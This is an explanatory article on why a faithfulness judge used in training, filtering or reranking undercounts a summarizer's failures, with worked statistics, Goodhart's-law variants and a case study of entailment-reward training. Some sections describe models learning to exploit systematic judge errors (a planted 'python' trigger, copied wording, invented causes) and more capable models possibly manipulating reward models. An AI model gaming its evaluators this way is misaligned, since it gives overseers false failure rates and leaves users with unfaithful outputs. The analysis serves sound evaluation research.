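# Why a faithfulness metric used in training cannot certify the trained model

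## Faithfulness metrics and what it takes to certify a failure rate

A faithfulness metric is a program that compares generated text with its source and scores whether the source supports it. Developers of summarizers, translators and question-answering systems use these metrics because human checking is slow. To check a summary of a long document properly, someone has to read the document. Developers use the metrics to estimate a finished system's failure rate, which is the share of its outputs that are actually unfaithful. They also use them to build the system, and a metric used that way is no longer a neutral measure of the system's failure rate.

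### Faithful, true, useful

Take a short source text:

The Norby ferry will stop running on 3 March so that engineers can repair its hull. The operator expects the work to take six weeks. Monthly pass holders can ride the number 12 bus for free in the meantime.

One summarizer writes, "The Norby ferry stops on 3 March for about six weeks of hull repairs, and pass holders can take the number 12 bus for free." Another writes, "The Norby ferry, damaged in a collision last month, stops on 3 March for about six weeks of hull repairs." The first summary is faithful because the source supports every claim in it. The second is unfaithful because the source doesn't mention a collision, even though the rest of the summary is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) call this a conjunctive rule, under which a single unsupported sentence fails the whole summary.

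Faithfulness to a source differs from truth. If the ferry really did hit a pier in February, the summary that mentions the collision is true but still unfaithful, because the source doesn't support it. If the operator misprinted the date, a faithful summary repeats the misprint. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) notes that LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark of human-labeled claims, follows this convention. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, by the benchmark's maintainers, calls the property grounded factuality and asks only whether the context logically supports the statement.

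A faithful summary may also be unhelpful. "Ferry services at Norby will change in March" is faithful but of little help to a passenger. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark of questions about long documents. The benchmark uses a separate check to disqualify answers that do not address the request. Without this check, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could score perfectly by replying that the company faced challenges.

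### Kinds of judge

A judge is any automatic metric or model that scores how faithful an output is to its source. All judges take the source and the output as input, but they differ in how they compute the score.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. When the model is used to judge a summary, the source is the premise and one sentence of the summary is the hypothesis. The sentence counts as unsupported if it contradicts the source or if, like the ferry collision, it neither follows from the source nor contradicts it.

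Question-answering metrics compare a summary with its source indirectly. A program writes questions about the summary, such as "What damaged the ferry?", and answers each one first from the summary and then from the source. The score measures how well the two sets of answers agree. In this example, the answer from the summary is "a collision", but the source contains no answer.

A small claim checker takes a document and a single sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1, and users usually set the cutoff at 0.5. The best-known family is from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). They had GPT-4 write passages in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences combined, then write new passages with one of the two sentences missing, so that the claim no longer follows. For other examples, they had GPT-4 summarize a passage from a human-written document in one sentence, then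 deleted the passage's sentences one at a time to find out which deletions left the summary unsupported. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Training on these and 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset brought a model with 770 million parameters close to GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives instructions, the source and the output, and returns a verdict. It can judge a whole answer at once, but its verdicts depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on about 400 human-labeled responses. With one template, GPT-4o passed 98% of the unfaithful responses. With another, it passed 18% of them but also rejected 39% of the faithful ones. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a choice from a fixed list, with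 a probability, and write no text.

Researchers usually score a system by averaging verdicts. In *PrefixNLI* (2025), for example, a summary's score is the share of its sentences that a MiniCheck model marks as supported, and the system's score is the mean over all summaries. This is more lenient than the conjunctive rule, since a four-sentence summary with one invented sentence still scores 0.75.

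### How accurate good judges are

A judge can accept an unfaithful output (a false pass) or flag a faithful one, so it takes two numbers to describe its accuracy. The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of unfaithful outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of faithful outputs that it accepts. Balanced accuracy, the usual headline figure, is the average of the two, so a coin flip scores 50%. Most benchmark papers treat "supported" as the positive class and therefore report the detection rate as the "true-negative rate".

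On the 2024 version of LLM-AggreFact, Tang and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 66.5% for QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, and 67.9% for the better version of SummaC, an entailment metric. Their own best checker scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the best published average, on a version with one more dataset, was about 79.5%, a gain of about four points in two and a half years. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker that combines several models and matches the 79.5% average.

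Average scores can hide how many failures a judge misses. In a test by do Rosario and Atef, who also work for a vendor, GPT-6 Astra and a cheap decision model called Jev each judged 495 claims. Their balanced accuracy was within a point of each other, but Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 14%. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 long responses, 68 of them unfaithful. Of the two judges they chose, GPT-5 flagged 46 of the 68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33. Some of the figures below are calculated from percentages in the papers.

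| Judge and test material | Source | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision model, mean of 11 datasets | Hobbs and Hinson | 66.6% | 89.1% |
| The same model, news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) only | Hobbs and Hinson | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| GauntletScore, mean of 11 datasets | Hobbs and Hinson | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| Jev, 495 claims | Do Rosario and Atef | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 495 claims | Do Rosario and Atef | 85.9% | 73.4% |
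| GPT-5, 320 long responses | Cheng and colleagues | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 320 long responses | Cheng and colleagues | 48.5% | 83.3% |

The news summaries row is the most important. A typical unfaithful output there is a summary of several sentences with one wrong detail, like the collision in the ferry summary. A judge whose average performance looks respectable misses nearly two in three unfaithful news summaries.

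A detector's accuracy depends as much on the difficulty of the examples as on their format. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from article summaries that existing detectors disagreed about, and found that those detectors were only about 50% accurate on them. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached 84% balanced accuracy on the same benchmark with a new prompting method. A small Llama model reached 61% with the same method.

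The human labels are also sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that annotators had labeled faithful but in which five language models each flagged at least one unsupported sentence. In one of their four benchmarks, 40% of the "faithful" summaries met this description, and when an annotator reviewed a sample, 22 of the 28 sentences that all five models had flagged were unfaithful. In another benchmark the share was only 2%. Some annotators seem to pass summaries that are mostly right, so a judge can score well by being equally lenient.

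### How a judge enters a system

The most direct route is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a model writes long answers from retrieved passages and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor of the MiniCheck models, scores each sentence. The reward is the share of sentences that score above a threshold. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, the best gets a weight of about 1.4, the worst gets about -1.4, and the other two get zero. Every word of an answer receives that answer's weight, whether or not the word affected the score.

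A judge can instead supply preference pairs. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), a model writes several candidate summaries of a patient's records, a claim verifier scores them, and the scores help decide which candidate becomes the preferred member of a pair (y⁺) and which the rejected one (y⁻). Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimizes

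−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a summary, π₀ the probability under the frozen starting model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one. No judge runs during this stage, and its verdicts are already in the pairs. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs that draw on several judges at once.

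Data filtering happens even earlier. A team uses a judge to score pairs of sources and summaries, discards those below a threshold and trains on the rest, so the model imitates only text that passed. Filters are easy to forget because they don't appear in the training objective. When Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck, they kept a passage as a negative example only after GPT-4 had confirmed that it no longer supported the fact in question. Cheng and colleagues used an automated critic to discard question-answer pairs from a search benchmark when the source documents did not strictly support the answer.

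Reranking selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. In best-of-n reranking, the model writes n candidates and the system returns the one the judge scores highest. The work on patient records includes a best-of-8 version as a baseline, which requires eight generations and eight verifier passes for every summary a user sees. Even a team that does none of this may use a judge to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to release.

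A judge is a training judge for a system if it influenced that system by any of these routes, including checkpoint choice, and a reserved judge if its scores had no influence on the system. The same judge can therefore be a training judge for one summarizer and a reserved judge for another.

### How one judge comes to hold both roles

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models, which score outputs during training, and evaluation metrics, which score them afterward, are the same kind of function because both take generated text and return a quality score. Separate research communities study the two and seldom cite each other. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up less than a tenth of the total. As a result, useful metrics get overlooked. On hard cases in a reward-model benchmark,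 a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but the benchmark's original evaluation had not included any such metric.

Although the literatures are separate, tools move between them. Gehrmann gives the example of BLEURT, which was introduced as a metric in 2020, went through a public comparison of metrics and was being tested as a reward model by 2021. Faithfulness checkers are also used for both purposes. *PrefixNLI* uses Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B for evaluation on the ground that it was the best available, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* uses the same checker as its reward. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but a team that wants the most accurate reward, and later the most accurate evaluation, will pick the same checker from the same leaderboard for both unless it takes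 care not to.

Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods but insists that "one cannot be used to replace the other", and cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### What certifying a failure rate demands

Software testers call the procedure that decides whether each test output passes or fails a test oracle. For a summarizer, the oracle might be a panel of careful readers. More often it is a judge, and then the share of outputs it flags mixes real failures with false alarms. If f is the failure rate, d the judge's detection rate and s its specificity, then

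flagged share = d·f + (1 − s)·(1 − f).

Suppose a judge with a specificity of 89% flags 166 of 1,000 summaries. If its detection rate is 67%, then 100 summaries are unfaithful. The judge catches 67 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 900. If its detection rate is 33%, about 255 summaries are unfaithful. The failure rate therefore can't be calculated from the number of flags alone. Statistical corrections that solve for it also need the judge's detection rate and specificity.

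Taking d and s from a benchmark can lead to a wrong estimate of the failure rate. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran five judges on summaries of broadcast interviews, where all five had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%. Three judges underestimated every summarizer's error rate, by up to 13 percentage points, and the other two overestimated it. The pattern changed unpredictably on other datasets.

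Part of the reason is that a judge's detection rate depends on what the system writes. Godbole and Jia found that on summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused much of the source's wording. The same judge, on the same documents, will therefore have a lower detection rate d for a summarizer that copies heavily and adds one invented claim than for one that paraphrases.

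Certifying a failure rate therefore requires knowing the judge's detection rate and specificity on this system's own outputs. In practice someone other than the judge, normally a human reader, has to find a fair sample of the system's unfaithful outputs, including those the judge passed. Godbole and Jia likewise urge human validation for every new domain and every new system. When failures are rare, finding enough of them means labeling many outputs. AggreFact-CNN has 558 labeled summaries but only 57 unsupported ones, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

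### Held-out documents and reserved judges

Machine learning researchers usually guard against inflated results by testing a model on held-out documents, which played no part in its training. This shows whether performance carries over to new documents, but the metric that scores them may still be the one used in training.

Jacovi and colleagues keep 859 of their 1,719 test prompts private so that nobody can train on them. They also name the three judge models and publish the judges' prompts, which is good scientific practice. A developer could therefore use the same judges as a reward. The private documents would still be new to the resulting model, but it would have been trained to score well with the judges that evaluate it. Nothing suggests that any developer has done this, but keeping the test prompts private would not prevent it.

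*Copying Is Not Grounding* takes both precautions separately. Three collections of questions stay out of training, so a gain on them cannot come from fitting the training data. Two checkers that gave no reward, MiniCheck-Flan-T5-Large and AlignScore, score the answers. The experiments in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning over documents, also use different judges for training and scoring. A reward model built on Qwen3 guides training, and Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B score the result. Neither scoring judge is used in training, but Qwen3.5-27B comes from the same model family as the reward model, and even a judge kept out of training may make the same errors as the training judge.

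In the ferry example, suppose the judge tends to miss invented causes, and training on its scores has taught the summarizer to add them. The summarizer will also add them when it summarizes a notice published this morning, which no training set could contain, and the same judge will miss them there too.

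## Why a judge that shaped the outputs undercounts their failures

The ferry summarizer developed its flaw in training, but a judge can also undercount failures when there has been no training. This happens when a team discards the summaries its judge flags and then uses the same judge to estimate the failure rate of the rest.

### What a filter leaves behind

As before, let f be the summarizer's failure rate, d the judge's detection rate and s its specificity. Of all the summaries written, a share f(1 − d) is unfaithful and gets through the filter, and a share (1 − f)s is faithful and gets through. So

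failure rate after filtering = f(1 − d) / [ f(1 − d) + (1 − f)s ].

Suppose a team screens 1,000 summaries, 100 of them unfaithful, using a judge with a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The judge catches 80 of the unfaithful summaries and passes 20. It also passes 855 of the 900 faithful ones and wrongly rejects 45. The team keeps the 875 summaries that passed, of which 20, or 2.3%, are unfaithful. If the team runs the same judge over those 875, the reported failure rate will be zero, because the judge has already accepted every one.

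The filter was worth having because it cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.3%, but the judge can't measure the failures that remain. It detects none of them, although the same judge still detects 80% of the failures in the summarizer's raw output.

A worse judge would also find no failures in the outputs it shaped. The decision model that missed nearly two in three unfaithful news summaries in Hobbs and Hinson's test would reduce a 10% failure rate only to 6.7%. A judge that accepted everything would leave the rate at 10% and also measure it as zero.

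### Three thousand clean verdicts

Finding no failures in a large sample is normally good evidence that failures are rare. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30. If an event has probability f and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

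By this rule, 3,000 summaries with no flags would suggest a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If the summaries came through the filter above, the true rate is 2.3%, which is 23 times that bound, and a careful reader should find about 69 unfaithful ones. Testing more summaries widens the gap. With 30,000 summaries and no flags, the apparent bound falls to 0.01%, but the true rate is still 2.3%.

The rule assumes that the counter notices every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no events. If a judge catches only a share d of the failures in the outputs under test, each output has a probability of about d·f of being correctly flagged, and the bound on f becomes 3/(d·n). For 3,000 clean verdicts, the bound is 0.125% at a detection rate of 80% and 1% at 10%. There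 is no bound when the detection rate is zero, as it is for outputs that the same judge has already filtered.

### Random misses and misses that depend on the text

All of this assumes that a judge always gives the same text the same verdict. Suppose instead that the judge had an independent 80% chance of catching an unfaithful summary on every call. A second pass over the 875 summaries would then catch 16 of the remaining 20 failures and wrongly flag about 43 of the 855 faithful summaries. About 0.5% of the summaries left would be unfaithful. The second pass would be as informative as the first, because filtering would not have lowered the detection rate.

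If the misses depend on the text, the second pass catches none of the 20. This applies to entailment models and small claim checkers, which normally compute the same score every time for the same source and summary. A prompted language model that samples its answer is somewhere in between. Its verdict may change from call to call, but some unfaithful summaries are much harder for it to catch than others.

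Repeating the call and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) show in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that a majority over an odd number of calls raises the judge's accuracy on texts where it is above one half and lowers it where it is below. For example, a majority of three catches a failure about 90% of the time if a single call catches it 80% of the time, but only about 22% of the time if a single call catches it 30% of the time.

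The distinction matters even more in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the response. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

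Two of the experiments they review show how much the effects of incorrect rewards can differ. Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned credit and right ones didn't. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues planted a systematic error in an arithmetic checker, making it accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right on the first try, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker. When a planted trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

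### Best-of-n as a winner's curse

If a judge returned only "pass" or "fail", best-of-n reranking would be the same as filtering. At least one of 16 candidates would almost always pass, and a summary picked at random from those that passed would be unfaithful 2.3% of the time, regardless of n. But most judges return a graded score, and picking the highest-scoring candidate selects more strongly for both quality and the judge's errors.

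In the simplest model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, a value that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses in a similar calculation. The highest of 16 candidates' scores therefore averages 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.5.

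To find how much of this is quality, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both means are zero, the expected true quality of a candidate is its score multiplied by

Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ].

Here both variances are 1, so the factor is one half and the winner's true quality averages about 1.25. The other 1.25 is error that happened to favor this candidate. The same judge would give the winner 2.5 again, while a second judge with independent errors would give it 1.25 on average.

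| Candidates (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Overstatement | Upper bound on divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 3.17 |

In this model, reranking improves the output and more candidates improve it further, but the overstatement also grows. Its size depends heavily on the spread of the judge's errors. With 16 candidates and half the spread, the winner scores 1.97 and its true quality is 1.58. With twice the spread, it scores 3.95 and its true quality is only 0.79.

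Statisticians call this the winner's curse or, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Similarly, when a team uses a judge's scores to pick the best of three equally good checkpoints, the winning score overstates that checkpoint's quality on average.

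Real judges behave this way too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds and were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They then used one model at a time to rerank candidate outputs, and that model scored the outputs it ranked first higher than the other models did.

The factor of one half depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error, and finds that normal errors do only limited harm. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so the highest-scoring outputs tend to be worse than those just below them. A faithfulness judge's errors might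 have such a tail if a rare phrase gives an unsupported sentence a near-perfect score.

The last column of the table shows how far reranking can move the outputs away from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for best-of-n it is at most

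log n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier papers, including Gao and colleagues' paper, treated this expression as the exact value. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to repeat an output among its n candidates, but otherwise it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

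Best-of-16 selection can make a given kind of error at most 16 times as common, because the winner can contain the error only if at least one of the 16 candidates does. An invented cause that appears in 1 in 1,000 summaries can therefore appear in at most 16 in 1,000 selected summaries, but training could raise its rate beyond that limit.

### Training changes the detection rate

Unlike reranking, training changes the model that produces the outputs. Many training methods maximize the judge's score minus a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the trained model produces each output with a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β).

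Suppose that, for the 1,000 summaries in the filter example, the judge scores accepted summaries 1 and flagged ones 0, β is 0.25, and the mix of summaries is the same for every source. By this formula, training multiplies the weight of every accepted summary by e⁴, or about 55, relative to the flagged ones. The trained model's failure rate is 2.4%. The judge flags 0.26% of its outputs, and many of those flags are false alarms. The judge's detection rate has fallen from 80% to 7%, although the model has learned no new kind of error and the judge has not changed. As β approaches zero, the results approach the filter's, with a true failure rate of 2.3% and a reported rate of zero.

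In this ideal solution, the unfaithful summaries that the judge misses never become more common relative to the faithful ones it accepts, because both score 1, but in real training they can. A model usually can't tell in advance which of its faithful summaries the judge will wrongly flag, so at a specificity of 95%, its faithful summaries score 0.95 on average. If the model finds a kind of invention that the judge always accepts, summaries containing it score 1, so training favors them over faithful summaries.

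The trained model's reported failure rate m follows the same identity as the flagged share of any system:

m = d·f + (1 − s)(1 − f).

Here d and s are the judge's detection rate and specificity on the new model's outputs, and their values from before training no longer apply. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state the identity in terms of accuracy and invert it to correct a reported rate when d and s are known. They show that an ordinary judge can err in either direction. One that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above. Selection by the judge only lowers the reported failure rate, because it removes failures the judge detects, which lowers d, and faithful outputs the judge rejects, which raises s.

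If we ignore false alarms, m = d·f. Suppose that, of the 100 failures per 1,000 summaries before training, 80 are of a kind the judge always catches, such as wrong dates, and 20 are of a kind it always misses, such as plausible but unsupported causes. After training, the judge measures a failure rate of 1%. That figure is consistent with very different outcomes.

| Per 1,000 summaries | Failures caught | Failures missed | Reported rate | Detection rate | True failure rate |
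|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 8% | 80% | 10% |
| After, if both kinds shrink equally | 10 | 2.5 | 1% | 80% | 1.25% |
| After, if the missed kind stays as common | 10 | 20 | 1% | 33% | 3% |
| After, if the missed kind spreads | 10 | 90 | 1% | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, the reader still gets 100 unfaithful summaries in every 1,000, as many as before training, but the developer sees the reported rate fall from 8% to 1%. The developer can't use the judge's output alone to tell this case from the one where the true rate is 1.25%.

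Error rates can differ widely between systems even when the judge isn't told which system produced the output. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that graded software agents on web tasks. The judges identified 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of the runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. These figures don't prove that length was the cause, but error rates measured on an agent with short runs would not apply to one with long runs.

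Small shifts in a judge's error rates can reverse a comparison between two versions of a system. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version produces good outputs 65% of the time, 2 points more often than the old one. If the judge is 3 points less likely to accept a good output from the new version, the new version scores 0.25 points lower than the old one. If the judge was used to train the new version, the error would probably favor the new version instead. When 35% of outputs are bad, a 10-point drop in the share of them that the judge detects raises the score by 3.5 points with no real improvement. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded became stronger.

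### Why fresh documents do not help

Whether held-out documents correct an inflated score depends on where the inflation comes from. The difference between a reported failure rate and the true one has two parts:

reported rate − true rate = sampling error + judge error.

The sampling error is the difference between the rate the judge reports on the test documents and the rate it would report on all documents of that kind. The judge error is the difference between that second rate and the true rate. Fresh documents remove the bias from tuning to a particular test set, and a larger test set reduces chance variation, but neither affects the judge error. For the filtered summaries, the judge would report a rate of zero on any set of documents, so the sampling error is zero and the judge error is −2.3 percentage points.

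Ordinary overfitting is part of the sampling error. Hu and Tang studied it in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of problems. The tasks, such as math word problems, have known answers, so the grading is not in dispute. When the loop reused 16 problems to choose among rewrites, its final score exceeded its accuracy on held-out problems by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 problems, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 problems the loop had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

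In this setting, fresh data is the right remedy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that it used to be the only known safe one, and that it required a new test set every time an earlier result had influenced the model. Overfitting from test-set reuse is often milder than this suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts that researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, image benchmarks the field had reused for years, found little or no such overfitting. Absolute scores dropped, but the models that had done better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. These results are reassuring about test-set reuse, but they don't apply to a judge whose verdicts were the training target, because those benchmarks compare each answer with a fixed label.

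Research on automated decisions offers a closer parallel. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined a common practice in which researchers fit a model to predict outcomes, use it to choose the best action for each person, and then use the same model's predictions to estimate how much the choices helped. They designed a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no method could do better than chance, but the standard approach still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

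Bastani and colleagues show that when models' errors are systematic, splitting the data does not give the protection many researchers expect. In a split, one model makes the choices and another, trained on separate data, evaluates them. But a standard technique for preventing overfitting, for example, pulls predictions toward zero wherever data are scarce. Two models trained on different halves of the data will both do this in the same places, so the second model's evaluation will not reveal the first one's mistakes. Predicting employment is very different from checking summaries, but in both cases something with consistent errors selects the outputs and then grades them.

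A trained summarizer carries its habits over to new documents, as in the ferry example. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained a model with a judge that scores each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. That part of the gain depended on the wording. New questions would not have revealed this, because the model would have worded its answers to them in the same way.

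### Which kind of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to almost any measure that becomes less reliable when it is optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a special case of the law, in which the measure is the score on a finite set of examples.

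Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The best-of-16 calculation is the textbook example, where half of the winner's score is error. The filter is another example, and Manheim and Garrabrant's basic setup is itself a filter that admits everything scoring above a threshold. They regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest variant, because when errors are normally distributed, true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly.

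Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the last row of the training table, for example, the judge caught 80% of failures in the outputs on which the team tested it, but training moved the model to outputs where the judge catches 10%. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the damage in their experiments to this mechanism. They optimized models against one reward model and scored the results with a larger one that served as the ground truth. The larger model's score rose at first and then fell, which can't happen in the simple model with normal errors.

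Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. The bias toward copied wording that Godbole and Jia found may be an example. A judge may rely on shared wording because, in ordinary summaries, claims that share wording with the source are usually supported by it. A summarizer that learns to copy more words from the source will then score higher, whether or not its claims are better supported. The reported-rate identity also covers this case, since the extra copying lowers d, but it doesn't explain why d fell.

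Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals, for example a vendor who knows which judge a customer will use and tunes a product to score well on it. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, as in the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Rewarding a model for high scores from a judge resembles this, but the calculations above don't assume that the model aims to deceive the judge, because the reweighting formula produces the undercount by itself. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because they considered their GPT-3-based models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable systems.

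## Training on an entailment score, checked by human readers

Most of the effects described so far were shown with invented numbers. Testing them on a real system requires a model trained on a judge, the judge's scores for that model, and human verdicts on the model's outputs. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) published all three in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their models are old, but the paper is still the clearest early test, because they used one judge in several ways and had people check most of the results.

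### The reward and the data

Roit and colleagues worked mainly with XSum, a collection of 200,000 BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains a name, a number or a job title that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a summarizer that imitates these examples learns to add details that are missing from the source. Raters who checked a sample of the opening sentences found only 23.6% fully supported by the rest of the article.

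The team first trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters in its largest version, to imitate the BBC sentences. They then continued with reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, and an entailment model checks it as a whole against the article. The last token of the summary earns the reward

log Pr(entailment | article, summary),

and every earlier token earns zero. The logarithm makes clear failures expensive. An entailment probability of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives −0.7, and a probability of 0.99 gives −0.01. Once the judge accepts a summary with near certainty, the model has almost nothing left to gain from changing it, even if the summary is wrong.

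With the KL penalty included, the total reward for a summary y of an article x is

(1 − α) log Pr(entailment | x, y) − α log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where π₀ is the supervised model and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the ideal solution given earlier, training multiplies the starting probability of each summary by its entailment probability raised to the power (1 − α)/α. Roit and colleagues trained a strongly regularized model with α = 0.2, where the power is 4, and a weakly regularized one with α = 0.1, where it is 9. A summary with an even chance of entailment therefore loses a factor of 16 in the first case and 512 in the second, relative to one the judge is sure of. The two models also differ in sampling temperature (0.3 for the strongly regularized model, 1 for the other), so the contrast between them isn't due to the penalty alone.

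The same entailment model supplied the reward and the headline faithfulness score, which is the share of summaries it accepts at a cutoff of 0.5. It also filtered the data for a comparison system, which was trained by ordinary supervised learning on only the 60% of training pairs that the entailment model accepted. Of the four systems, only the plain supervised summarizer was trained without the entailment model, so the score is a held-out measure for that system alone.

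### What the readers found

Three raters read each system's summaries of 100 test articles and answered yes or no to whether the article supported everything in the summary.

| System | Accepted by the judge | Fully supported, according to raters | Ceiling on the judge's detection rate | Failures missed per 100 summaries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 50% | 37 |
| Supervised on filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 37% | 43 |
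| Strongly regularized | 83.2% | 39.0% | 28% | 44 |
| Weakly regularized | 94.7% | 56.6% | 12% | 38 |

Training on the judge made the summaries much more faithful. The weakly regularized model wrote fully supported summaries twice as often as the supervised one. The raters also found that it captured the article's main idea more often (78% against 62%), was more often concise (61% against 35%), and was no less comprehensible. Filtering the data helped far less, with a four-point gain that is within the margin of error.

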